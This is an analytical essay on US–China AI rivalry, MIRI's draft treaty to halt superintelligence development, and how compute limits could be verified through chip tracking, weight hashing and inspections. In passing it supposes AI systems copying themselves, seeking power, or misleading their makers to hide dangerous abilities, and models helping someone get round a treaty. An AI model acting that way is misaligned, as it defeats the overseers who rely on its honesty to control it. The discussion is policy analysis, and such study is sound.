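The rival may not need complete reassurance, because it may doubt that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that Washington would abuse it. Suppose China rates the harm from losing its sovereignty at 20 and the harm from a preventive war at 3. It will attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 15 per cent. If it gives each of the three conditions a 60 per cent chance, the overall chance is about 22 per cent. Measures that cut the chance of abuse to 40 per cent would reduce the overall chance to about 14 per cent, which is enough to prevent the war.

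**Diplomacy** is the easiest of these measures to take. Regular contact gives a rival some evidence of American aims and some warning if they change. But a government that planned to dominate would give the same reassurances, and public pledges add little credibility unless someone would punish the government for breaking them. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.

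**Rules in a model's specification**, the document in which a developer sets out how its AI should behave, would go further. The United States could get developers to include respect for other countries' sovereignty, much like the rule Delaney mentioned against helping to overthrow foreign governments. Writing the rule is easy, but making AI obey it reliably is an unsolved technical problem, and anyone with access to the weights can cheaply remove the training that instills it. A rival would have to check that the known systems follow the rule and that there are no secret ones without it. Even an obedient system might help invent something that people could later use as a weapon, or help build a successor without the rule. A rule strict enough to prevent both could block useful research and make it harder to correct the AI if its original instructions were wrong.

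**Controls built into chips** could in principle stop AI from acquiring especially threatening abilities. But the technology may take several years to develop, and an AI that was good at general research would still worry a rival.

**Changes inside the American government** are easier to make. The president could appoint people with a record of caution about using force, but they might not stay long, or might act differently once they had overwhelming power. Agencies could limit access to models that lack the sovereignty rule and record any decision to remove the rule from a model. This would make misuse slower and more embarrassing, but would not prevent it. Congress could also get fuller reports on secret weapons programmes that use AI, though new rules for such weapons might convince a rival that the weapons were about to appear.

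**Congressional control over war** would make it harder for one leader to act alone, but it would also leave less freedom to respond quickly. Presidents have got round existing limits, ordering air strikes on Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without prior approval from Congress. One reform bill covered operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or were expected by the president to do so. It might not cover an AI-enabled attack, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. Exceptions to the reporting rules for covert operations could also keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

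### Making a broken promise costly or impossible

Patell and Guest also consider three more drastic mechanisms, which they recognise are far outside current policy. One is an **escrow**, in which the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its promise. If the assets were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then to attack. AI chips in a country where the United States had little control might work better. American developers could keep using them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. The rival might still doubt that losing the chips would matter to a country that AI had made vastly richer, or that the host could act before American forces recovered them.

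**Active shields**, which the engineer Eric Drexler described in 1987, are weapons with built-in limits on attack. Some would fire only after an adversary had attacked. Active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the American arsenal and nobody could secretly remove the limits. Those designed to fire only after an attack would also have to detect one correctly. The United States might feed them false evidence of an attack so that it could strike first, and an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler limit, such as one that disables a missile inside a certain country's airspace, would be harder to fool.

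**Automatic degradation** would damage American assets if sensors detected an American first strike, for instance by cutting the power to military data centres. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could report a serious breach, and United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic switch would be harder to evade if nobody could override it, but a false alarm could then be disastrous, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to fake one. The United States could also build new systems that the switch did not cover.

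The mechanisms that would most convince a rival therefore require the United States to give up much more control over its own forces. Patell and Guest think several weaker measures together might be enough while the rival remains uncertain. That is plausible if the rival is close to the point of attacking, as in the example above, but much less so if it is already sure that the United States can and will dominate it.

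### AI systems as guarantors of agreements

*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI could enforce agreements between states, which lack an enforcer. An AI with control over weapons might do this if both sides could be confident that it would follow the agreed rules indefinitely. The post credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Its title refers to the Thucydides trap, the danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one.

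In the three-period example at the start, an enforcer would make the rising state's promise binding, and each state would get 1.5 instead of 1.4. The enforcer could also reduce the problem of private information by receiving secrets from each side and confirming only what the other needed to know.

For this to work, AI systems would have to be able to draw up a deal, and leaders would have to trust them. Each side might suspect that the other had sabotaged the enforcer, and inspecting a model's weights does not reveal everything the model will do. The post suggests that the two sides' AIs could train a successor together or keep its weights in joint custody. It argues that some doubt is tolerable, because the deal only has to be better than war or defeat. Leaders may also come to trust AI more as they rely on it to run their armies and economies. But a leader who trusts his own country's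 AI may have little reason to trust a rival's. Patell and Guest's doubts about making AI obey a rule also apply even more strongly to an AI that controls weapons.

The main objection is that AI will also make the world change faster, which makes commitment problems worse. The post accepts this but argues that higher stakes will increase the pressure to negotiate. A reader responds that higher stakes could make the fear of losing intolerable and lead to war. Powell's condition for bargaining failure favours the objection, because a faster shift in power makes failure more likely, while multiplying all the values by the same number doesn't affect whether the condition holds. Higher stakes would help only if they made war more destructive relative to the prize.

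A trusted enforcer would get around Powell's condition by letting the rising state bind itself to make concessions later. But the enforcer would have to be ready before power shifts. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that building the system and learning to trust it could be slow, and that one state might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime.

Even a successful deal could be bad. According to the post, small agreements would probably grow into a permanent settlement that reflects each side's power when they made it. If the AIs were loyal to leaders rather than to their countries, those leaders could divide the world between themselves and permanently exclude everyone else. The prospect of permanence could also delay an agreement, because a state that is gaining power would do better to wait, even if its declining rival wanted to settle at once.

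## A draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence

If both powers agreed not to build superintelligence, neither would have to rely on the other's promises about how to use it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* turns this idea into fifteen draft articles. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI published it in November 2025, and a version without the articles appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already put a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development into treaty language.

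The draft treaty is meant to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict before training whether a system will have that ability, so the articles limit what inspectors can count, mainly chips and the computation used in training. Unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

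### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, which engineers call FLOP. It measures clusters of chips against the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs a report and approval in advance |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
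| Further training of a finished model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling of 10²⁴. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much training computation. Scher and colleagues compare setting a limit below existing levels to the scrapping of warships under the Washington Naval Treaty. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

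Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An owner outside the monitoring system could therefore break the lower limit fairly easily, but breaking the upper one would be impractical.

People could keep using existing models. Factories could keep making AI chips if inspectors could track every chip, although the coalition could cap annual production to prevent stockpiling. The coalition could also authorise larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

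The draft treaty would restrict research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general AI abilities.

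Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the other limits would fail without it. On past trends, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to drop to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, and eventually home computers. A single discovery can also reduce the requirement suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of seven.

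### One training project under the rules

Suppose an American company owns 1,000 H100s and wants to train a general-purpose assistant with 3 × 10²³ operations. The training itself would take about three and a half days.

The company's cluster is far above the limit of 16, so it must already be in a declared facility. The United States would have given the coalition a register of the cluster's location, the number and type of chips, and their serial numbers where available. The company can't avoid this by splitting the chips among 63 small sites, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to escape the rules.

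Before training starts, the company must give the coalition all the code and training data and an estimate of the total computation. The coalition's staff may examine the data under supervision at the company's site. American and Chinese inspectors must then both approve the project in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, so a project that relies on a new and better training method cannot proceed.

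During training, the coalition can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model and may tighten the limits based on the results. The company could not then improve the model with another 2 × 10²³ operations, because that exceeds the limit on further training. A successor that needed 2 × 10²⁴ operations would be illegal unless the coalition granted an exception, which either government could veto.

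### Who would decide

At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would run the monitoring, keep the list of approved techniques and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments agreed to it. Other countries could join the agreement, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members.

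The consensus rule favours restraint when somebody wants to train a model, because one refusal is enough to stop it. But it weakens restraint when China or the United States is suspected of a violation, because a short-notice inspection of a suspect site also needs the Council's consensus. Each country could block an inspection on its own territory and prevent the Council from finding it in violation. The Soviet Union had much the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention through its Security Council veto.

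The draft takes its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it. A similar rule would prevent a single member from blocking inspections in a larger council. Because the draft's council has only two members, the treaty would have to let either one insist on an inspection. As it stands, each government would have to rely on its own intelligence services in a serious dispute. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to want independent verification anyway, and the draft requires the Technical Body to pass them everything it learns.

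### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days. The Council may then impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If these measures fail, or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence may take "protective action", which can mean sabotage, seizing chips or destroying a data centre. That member must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action only afterwards and needs consensus, so an American or Chinese attacker could block a finding against itself.

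This is close to MAIM with written rules and peaceful ways to settle most disputes first. But it doesn't resolve the hardest case, where a nuclear power thinks an attack on its soil was unjustified and its promise not to retaliate offers little assurance.

The same threat applies to countries that never sign. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines, though non-members could still rent monitored chips remotely. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to be global, because a Chinese company might catch up six months into an American pause, and somebody else perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries. A halt might not survive even one country staying outside it and building superintelligence, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty survived although India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built bombs.

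A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it. The draft therefore bases the use of force against outsiders on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter. The Charter describes that right as applying when a state has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it allows a state to strike first, even when an attack is imminent. An attack to stop a foreign training run would be much harder to justify.

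Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies that joined forces against an urgent common threat. The comparison works for countries that see the threat, but to others the coalition could look like two great powers reserving a technology for themselves, and the Council's consensus rule would strengthen that impression. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join once they understand the danger, with access to chips as an incentive and sanctions as pressure if necessary. Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, would need a special arrangement. It already allows international nuclear inspections without being a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could accept AI inspections in a similar way.

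A member could withdraw on a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. It would still be open to attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms might constrain a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its AI industry before leaving. Scher and colleagues recognise the difficulty and mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would discourage withdrawal, but each power might also be tempted to use them as a weapon in other disputes.

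### How the halt would end

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research, which tries to make AI reliably do what people intend, has a record of success over several years and experts agree that its methods would work on superintelligence. They also want strong safeguards against misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

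The articles include none of these conditions. Both powers must consent to any change in the agreement, so either could keep the halt in place indefinitely. The country with more to gain from superintelligence might suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to prolong the halt. If they agreed to proceed, they would have to decide who controls the joint project, a problem that the Baruch Plan and later schemes for shared development also faced.

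### What each power gives up and gains

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI. It would also have to relax its restrictions on chip exports, because chip sales between members would be approved by default under the draft. Chinese inspectors would work inside American data centres and could veto any sizeable training run. They would see the code, which for new projects could contain only techniques that the coalition had approved.

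China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, and American inspectors would have the same powers in China. The research restrictions could hurt China's chip industry more than America's suppliers, because China is still building up production and would have to stop improving the technology. It could import chips more easily, but it would need American consent to buy the machines that make them. In return, it would have an equal vote with the United States, which is ahead of it.

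Each would gain time and some assurance that the other was not about to dominate it. In Chadefaux's terms, they would be bargaining over a source of power, which solves the commitment problem as long as chips remain the scarce input to AI development.

### The costs to users and science

A halt would forgo any benefits that larger general-purpose models could have brought to medicine, science and the economy. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, along with losses to industry and financial markets, because they think racing is worse. They also point to what would stay legal, including specialised tools. But much of the expected benefit of AI comes from general systems that can work on many problems, and specialised tools may not replace them.

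The limits on research would also affect safety work. Some AI companies hope to use advanced AI to solve the alignment problem, in which case a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve it, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. This is a good reason not to rely on the plan, but a weaker one for blocking it. The draft's exceptions for safety work may also be too narrow for researchers who need to study more capable models.

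Governments and scientists have restricted research before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to avoid the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Until 1996, the United States controlled encryption exports as if they were weapons, but strong encryption software spread abroad anyway. AI research looks more like encryption than bomb-making, since it can spread as text and code.

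Enforcing the limits could mean interviewing researchers, tracking their jobs and punishing forbidden work, and a repressive government could abuse these powers. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, one to ten people could control superintelligence, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would make abuse less likely. This comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is not, researchers would be surveilled for no benefit.

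### Limits that better algorithms could overtake

The research ban would slow improvements in algorithms but probably not stop them. The Technical Body would therefore test the models members could still train, and lower the limits if small models became more capable. Scher and colleagues concede that an entirely different kind of AI that needed few chips would be very hard to control.

A more immediate problem is that models can improve AI by doing research, without further training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter much. They wanted to halt development before such models existed, because monitoring what a model does is harder and more intrusive than monitoring training. Their assessment of model capabilities is now more than a year old. If coding agents are already as central to AI engineering as Rendall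 and colleagues think, an agreement signed now would leave in use models that could help someone get round it.

Keeping the chips is risky because a government that expelled the inspectors could quickly break the main limit of 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass it in less than three hours. A model trained at that limit would not necessarily be dangerous, but a run a hundred times larger would take only about 12 days. If members destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI, and they trust monitoring and the threat of force to deter a violator.

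### Would either government accept the premise?

In the preamble, governments would say they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI replies that political will often appears suddenly, and that a crisis, a near miss or public pressure could produce it.

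Many people, including AI researchers, take the danger seriously. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports building it. But the survey figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so a government that wants to dismiss them can easily do so.

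Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to motivate a halt. But as Katzke and Futerman's example showed, a government that fears defeat as much as extinction may accept such a risk if it expects its rival to build superintelligence. It might still expect this under a treaty if it doubted the inspections.

A halt would also ease other worries, such as mass unemployment and terrorists' use of AI, so a government might support one without believing that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Such a government would probably want weaker rules, though, because safeguards on finished models could deal with much of the terrorism problem without a ban on research or a threat to bomb data centres.

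### Red lines instead of a general halt

At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed narrower rules. AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or mislead their makers about whether they could do any of these things. Development could continue as long as no system crossed these red lines.

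Governments could accept such rules without agreeing that superintelligence threatens extinction, and would give up far less. But a developer may not discover that a system has crossed a line until after building it, and a system that misleads its makers could hide this. The limit on computation applies before training begins, but it also bans large models that would have been harmless.

Scher and colleagues propose a different set of red lines as a first step towards their own agreement. The American and Chinese leaders would promise not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Later steps would add warnings of major training runs, joint tests of verification and finally the binding limits. The early promises are easy to make, but they restrict only how governments use AI,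 so each government could keep them while racing to build a more powerful system.

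## Checking compliance: chips, data centres and research

The effectiveness of each limit in MIRI's draft treaty depends on how well inspectors can check compliance. They would mainly count chips, because data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide.

Advanced chips also come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the specialised packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a secret factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex for anyone to build today. But all these suppliers are in the United States or in places friendly to it, so China would probably want its own inspectors there before relying on the suppliers' figures.

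### Catching one chip from a forbidden run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design for checking compliance with limits on AI training. While a model is in training, each chip holds part of its weights, which change at every step. In this design, the chip's built-in software copies those weights at random moments and saves a hash, a short code computed from the copy. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but anyone who later receives the weights can check that they match it. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

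Inspectors then pick chips at random, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. The developer has to produce a transcript that accounts for each hash. Governments also track chips from the factory so that nobody can train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

A single chip is enough to expose a forbidden run, so inspectors can work from a sample. Suppose a country owns 100,000 H100s and the limit is the draft treaty's 10²⁴ operations. Weights are incriminating only if a chip saves them after the run has passed the limit, so Shavit calculates the odds of catching a run that continues to twice the limit. If the second half takes 30 days, it occupies about 386 chips. If each chip saves a copy of the weights every ten days on average, Shavit's formula implies that inspectors need to check about 630 chips a month for a 90 per cent chance of catching the run. A slower run is barely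 harder to catch, because it uses fewer chips but gives inspectors more chances to sample each one.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police a limit of roughly 10²⁵ operations across ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 nuclear inspectors in 2021. But the estimate depends heavily on the limit and the number of chips. For the draft treaty's limit and 20 million chips of H100 speed, the same formula gives around 1.5 million checks a year, which would take about 1,500 inspectors at Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks each.

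Shavit acknowledged gaps in the design. Buyers already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and there was no simple way to tell such work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Four questions for inspectors

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker wrote with four colleagues, breaks verification into four questions. Was the declared work done as described? Was it within the rules? Were the declared chips secretly used for anything else? Does the country have chips it never declared?

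A sensible cheat will commit the kind of breach that inspectors are worst at detecting. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of breaches on three of the questions but only 20 per cent on the fourth, a cheat faces a 20 per cent risk of being caught. A second, independent check that also catches 20 per cent of breaches on the fourth question would raise that risk to 36 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore want several layers of verification, so that inspectors could use any one of them to answer all four questions if the others failed. They describe six: security features inside chips, devices that record network traffic, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence.

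They think governments could eventually be confident in such a system, but their claim covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Five thousand H100s running at full speed for three months perform about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 40 times the draft treaty's ceiling. Their conclusion may therefore not hold for a limit as strict as MIRI's.

### Finding the chips

Verification would begin with each country declaring its large AI data centres and the chips in them, which requires no new technology. A declaration doesn't prove compliance by itself, but it makes any undeclared large AI data centre a breach, whatever it is used for. It also shows rivals where the country's most valuable computers are, which is one of the security risks of transparency.

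Inspectors could then visit the listed sites, count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras to show whether anyone moves the hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could do this immediately if they allowed access. A visit can confirm that the chips are where the owner said, but not what they are computing. Inspectors would also see the site's layout and security. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, advise governments to keep AI hardware away from secret military equipment so that later visits expose less. Shavit suggests sending selected servers to a neutral site after their owner has removed the storage.

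Inspectors could track random samples of new chips from the factory to the data centre and eventually to destruction. These checks would show whether new chips reach monitored sites and how many each buyer purchases. The methods are mostly ordinary record-keeping and inspection, but governments would have to set up a chip registry and get manufacturers to take part.

Chips already in use are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and it identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a fuller search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

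Satellites can look for data centres without anybody's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and typically needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on a building of its size. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The test did not include data centres whose owners were trying to hide them. Satellite images can show that a building looks like a data centre, but little more.

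Electricity records can support a suspicion but not confirm it, because smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Utilities also have to hand the records over, which may expose other industrial activity. Both methods exist today, but neither can show what a computer is doing.

### How many hidden chips would be enough

One H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day. The number of days a hidden cluster needs to reach a limit is the limit divided by that daily figure and by the number of chips. A limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 11,600 chip-days, so a cluster of 11,600 chips would reach it in about one day.

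The table applies this to three limits from proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The times are for chips running at full speed. At half speed, which is more realistic, they would double.

| Hidden H100s | What an observer might see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A unit the size of a 12-metre container | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
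| 10,000 | Large cooling plant and a 10-megawatt supply | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

A state that wanted to break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year or so would need a site large enough for satellites to have a good chance of finding it. Under a limit of 10²⁴, a fairly ordinary building would be big enough, and the training run could finish before anyone had arranged an inspection. A stricter limit protects better against dangerous training but is much harder to verify from outside.

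Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely more on tracking chips than on searching for secret buildings. Tracking also helps if a developer splits one training run among many small sites, none of which looks suspicious alone. But it has to account for nearly every chip, because a million missing chips of H100 speed could in principle perform 10²⁷ operations in about 12 days. Those chips would be much less dangerous scattered among hundreds of owners than held by one government, and a registry that only recorded them as missing could not show which was the case.

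### Checking what known chips are doing

The draft treaty lets data centres keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish this permitted work from forbidden training on the same chips. The most direct method is to re-run part of a declared training run and check whether the result matches the developer's record. A match is evidence that the declared data and code produced the declared model.

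Re-running all of the training would take as much computing as the original, so inspectors would re-run randomly chosen segments. Even honest records may not match the re-run exactly, because small differences in hardware can change the results. A developer might also invent a plausible record of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed tests for such forgeries, but Baker and colleagues list detecting deceptive code and data among the open problems.

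Re-running a model would also reveal nearly everything its developer wants to keep secret, unless there were special protection. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard. The developer's files would go in, the checks would run there, and only a short result would come out. Hashes would prove that these were the files the developer had used. Designing a centre that both governments would trust with such material is still a research problem.

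Inspectors could also check whether the declared work accounts for all the available chip time, a method called compute accounting. A centre with 100,000 H100s has three million chip-days in a 30-day month. If inspectors can explain 99 per cent of them, the remaining 30,000 are more than enough for two runs at the 10²⁴ limit. At a limit of 10²⁷, the same error would be harmless, because even the whole centre would need about four months to reach that limit.

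Power or temperature sensors could supply the data for this accounting. They fit existing chips and reveal much less than the code or the model would. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such measurements can reliably identify training if a state tries to disguise it, though temporary access to the code would help. Researchers have begun to study this problem. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) refers to recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips, including cases where someone hid training within declared everyday use.

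Devices on the network could give inspectors more information by recording samples of the data passing between chips, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers a schematic design for a gateway that captures a cluster's traffic for later checks. But the same device could be used to steal a model or sabotage the data centre. To reduce that risk, both countries could agree on a simple public design, supervise manufacture together and take apart randomly chosen devices. The most thorough version would still require changes to proprietary equipment next to the chips, and perhaps a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

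A less intrusive option would make large training runs impractical on chips that serve ordinary users. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside the group but a very slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger flow of data that many groups would need to train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to read any code. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, although other checks would also be necessary if 128 chips were enough to exceed the training limit.

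In principle, security features inside chips could give the clearest view of what the chips compute. Some chips already support confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The time future chips take to respond to signals from servers in known places could also confirm roughly where the chips are, without revealing an exact address.

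These features might not withstand an attack by a government that owns the chips. Intel reported that researchers found 55 flaws in 2024 in comparable security technologies made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Manufacturers cannot repair some flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing even four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### How long the tools would take

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. They think governments might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months, but new features inside chips would take several years to spread. Scher and Thiergart expect engineers could design and test one kind of add-on security processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods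 they describe need years of research before they can be used.

The estimate of several months seems too optimistic for a complete system. A device can be ready before anyone knows how to interpret its data, and Baker and colleagues still consider how to confirm from network traffic that a cluster did only its declared work an open problem. The two governments would also need time to try to break each other's devices. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that monitoring methods must still move beyond prototypes and demonstrations before they can withstand attacks by a state.

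An agreement need not wait for all of this technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors can often make up for missing technology if they have more access, for instance by staying at a data centre permanently. If neither side trusted the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Inspectors could then verify a great deal while learning little about past work, but both sides would lose the benefits of running existing models. Better devices would let them keep more of those benefits and make an agreement easier to verify.

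### Interviews, whistleblowers and research

People can reveal violations that equipment misses. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. These counts leave out many of the workers who build and maintain data centres. Any of these people might report a breach or reveal one when questioned. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews quickly, because neither needs new hardware. National intelligence services already do similar work without the other side's consent.

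When interviews reveal no violations, it is hard to know how much that proves, because a government can restrict a secret project to a few loyal people, watch them closely and threaten anyone who talks. Baker and colleagues suggest regular private meetings with inspectors, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. They also suggest limiting questions to agreed topics so that engineers don't reveal trade secrets. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people may need to know about a violation, so interviews and reporting could become less effective just as the technology becomes more dangerous.

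Checking a ban on research depends especially on monitoring people, since researchers can develop a better algorithm without a large facility. Barnett thinks interviews and job tracking could help for now, because relatively few people can advance the most capable systems and a government might struggle to recruit them secretly. But inspectors cannot easily show that a classified research programme does not exist, and a government may refuse to let them look even if it has nothing to hide. If AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring people won't be enough.

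The draft treaty's compute limits therefore depend on a research ban that is probably the hardest part of it to verify.

### Whether governments could lose the chance

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who works at MIRI, asks whether governments that decide to restrain AI later will still be able to. He takes the draft treaty as his model and looks for developments that would make it unworkable, such as algorithmic progress. The case for the treaty's research ban was based on the assumption that the computation needed for a given ability would fall threefold each year, but Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold.

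That range makes a large difference to what a hidden cluster could do. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. If computing requirements fall threefold each year, after three years the same cluster could match the result of such a run in about 14 months. If they fall sixtyfold each year, it would need about six months after one year.

Hardware is also spreading through smuggling and legal sales. A government that expects a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect. Better methods of training across distant sites would make small, unregistered clusters more useful. If more countries develop advanced AI, a deal between Washington and Beijing will cover less of it, and there will be more governments to persuade and inspect.

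Controlling training is no longer enough once a dangerous model exists. Training a leading system may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Barnett classifies these developments by how easily governments could reverse them. He thinks algorithmic progress and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to undo, and that scattered hardware would be hard to bring back under control. Flawed monitoring and a refusal to accept inspectors are reversible, since governments can, for example, replace a poor monitoring device later.

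Better tools could offset some of this. Harack and colleagues assumed rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across scattered sites, and still concluded that rules for data centres could become verifiable within a few years. Cheaper sensors and AI that helps inspectors analyse records would make monitoring smaller clusters practical. But most of these tools work only on chips that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as limits get lower, while monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain more reliable. Building a chip registry is therefore more urgent than perfecting monitoring devices.

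How fast the window closes also depends on what an agreement is for. Barnett wants governments to be able to stop anyone from ever training a catastrophically dangerous model, a standard that becomes harder to meet every year. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent a given ability from spreading, so they would use it to oversee the newest systems while societies prepare defences against what those systems can do. The newest systems are likely to keep needing very large clusters even as older abilities become cheap to reproduce. An agreement to slow the largest projects for a few years could therefore survive trends that would defeat a ban lasting decades, unless a smaller project could already build something that no defence can handle.

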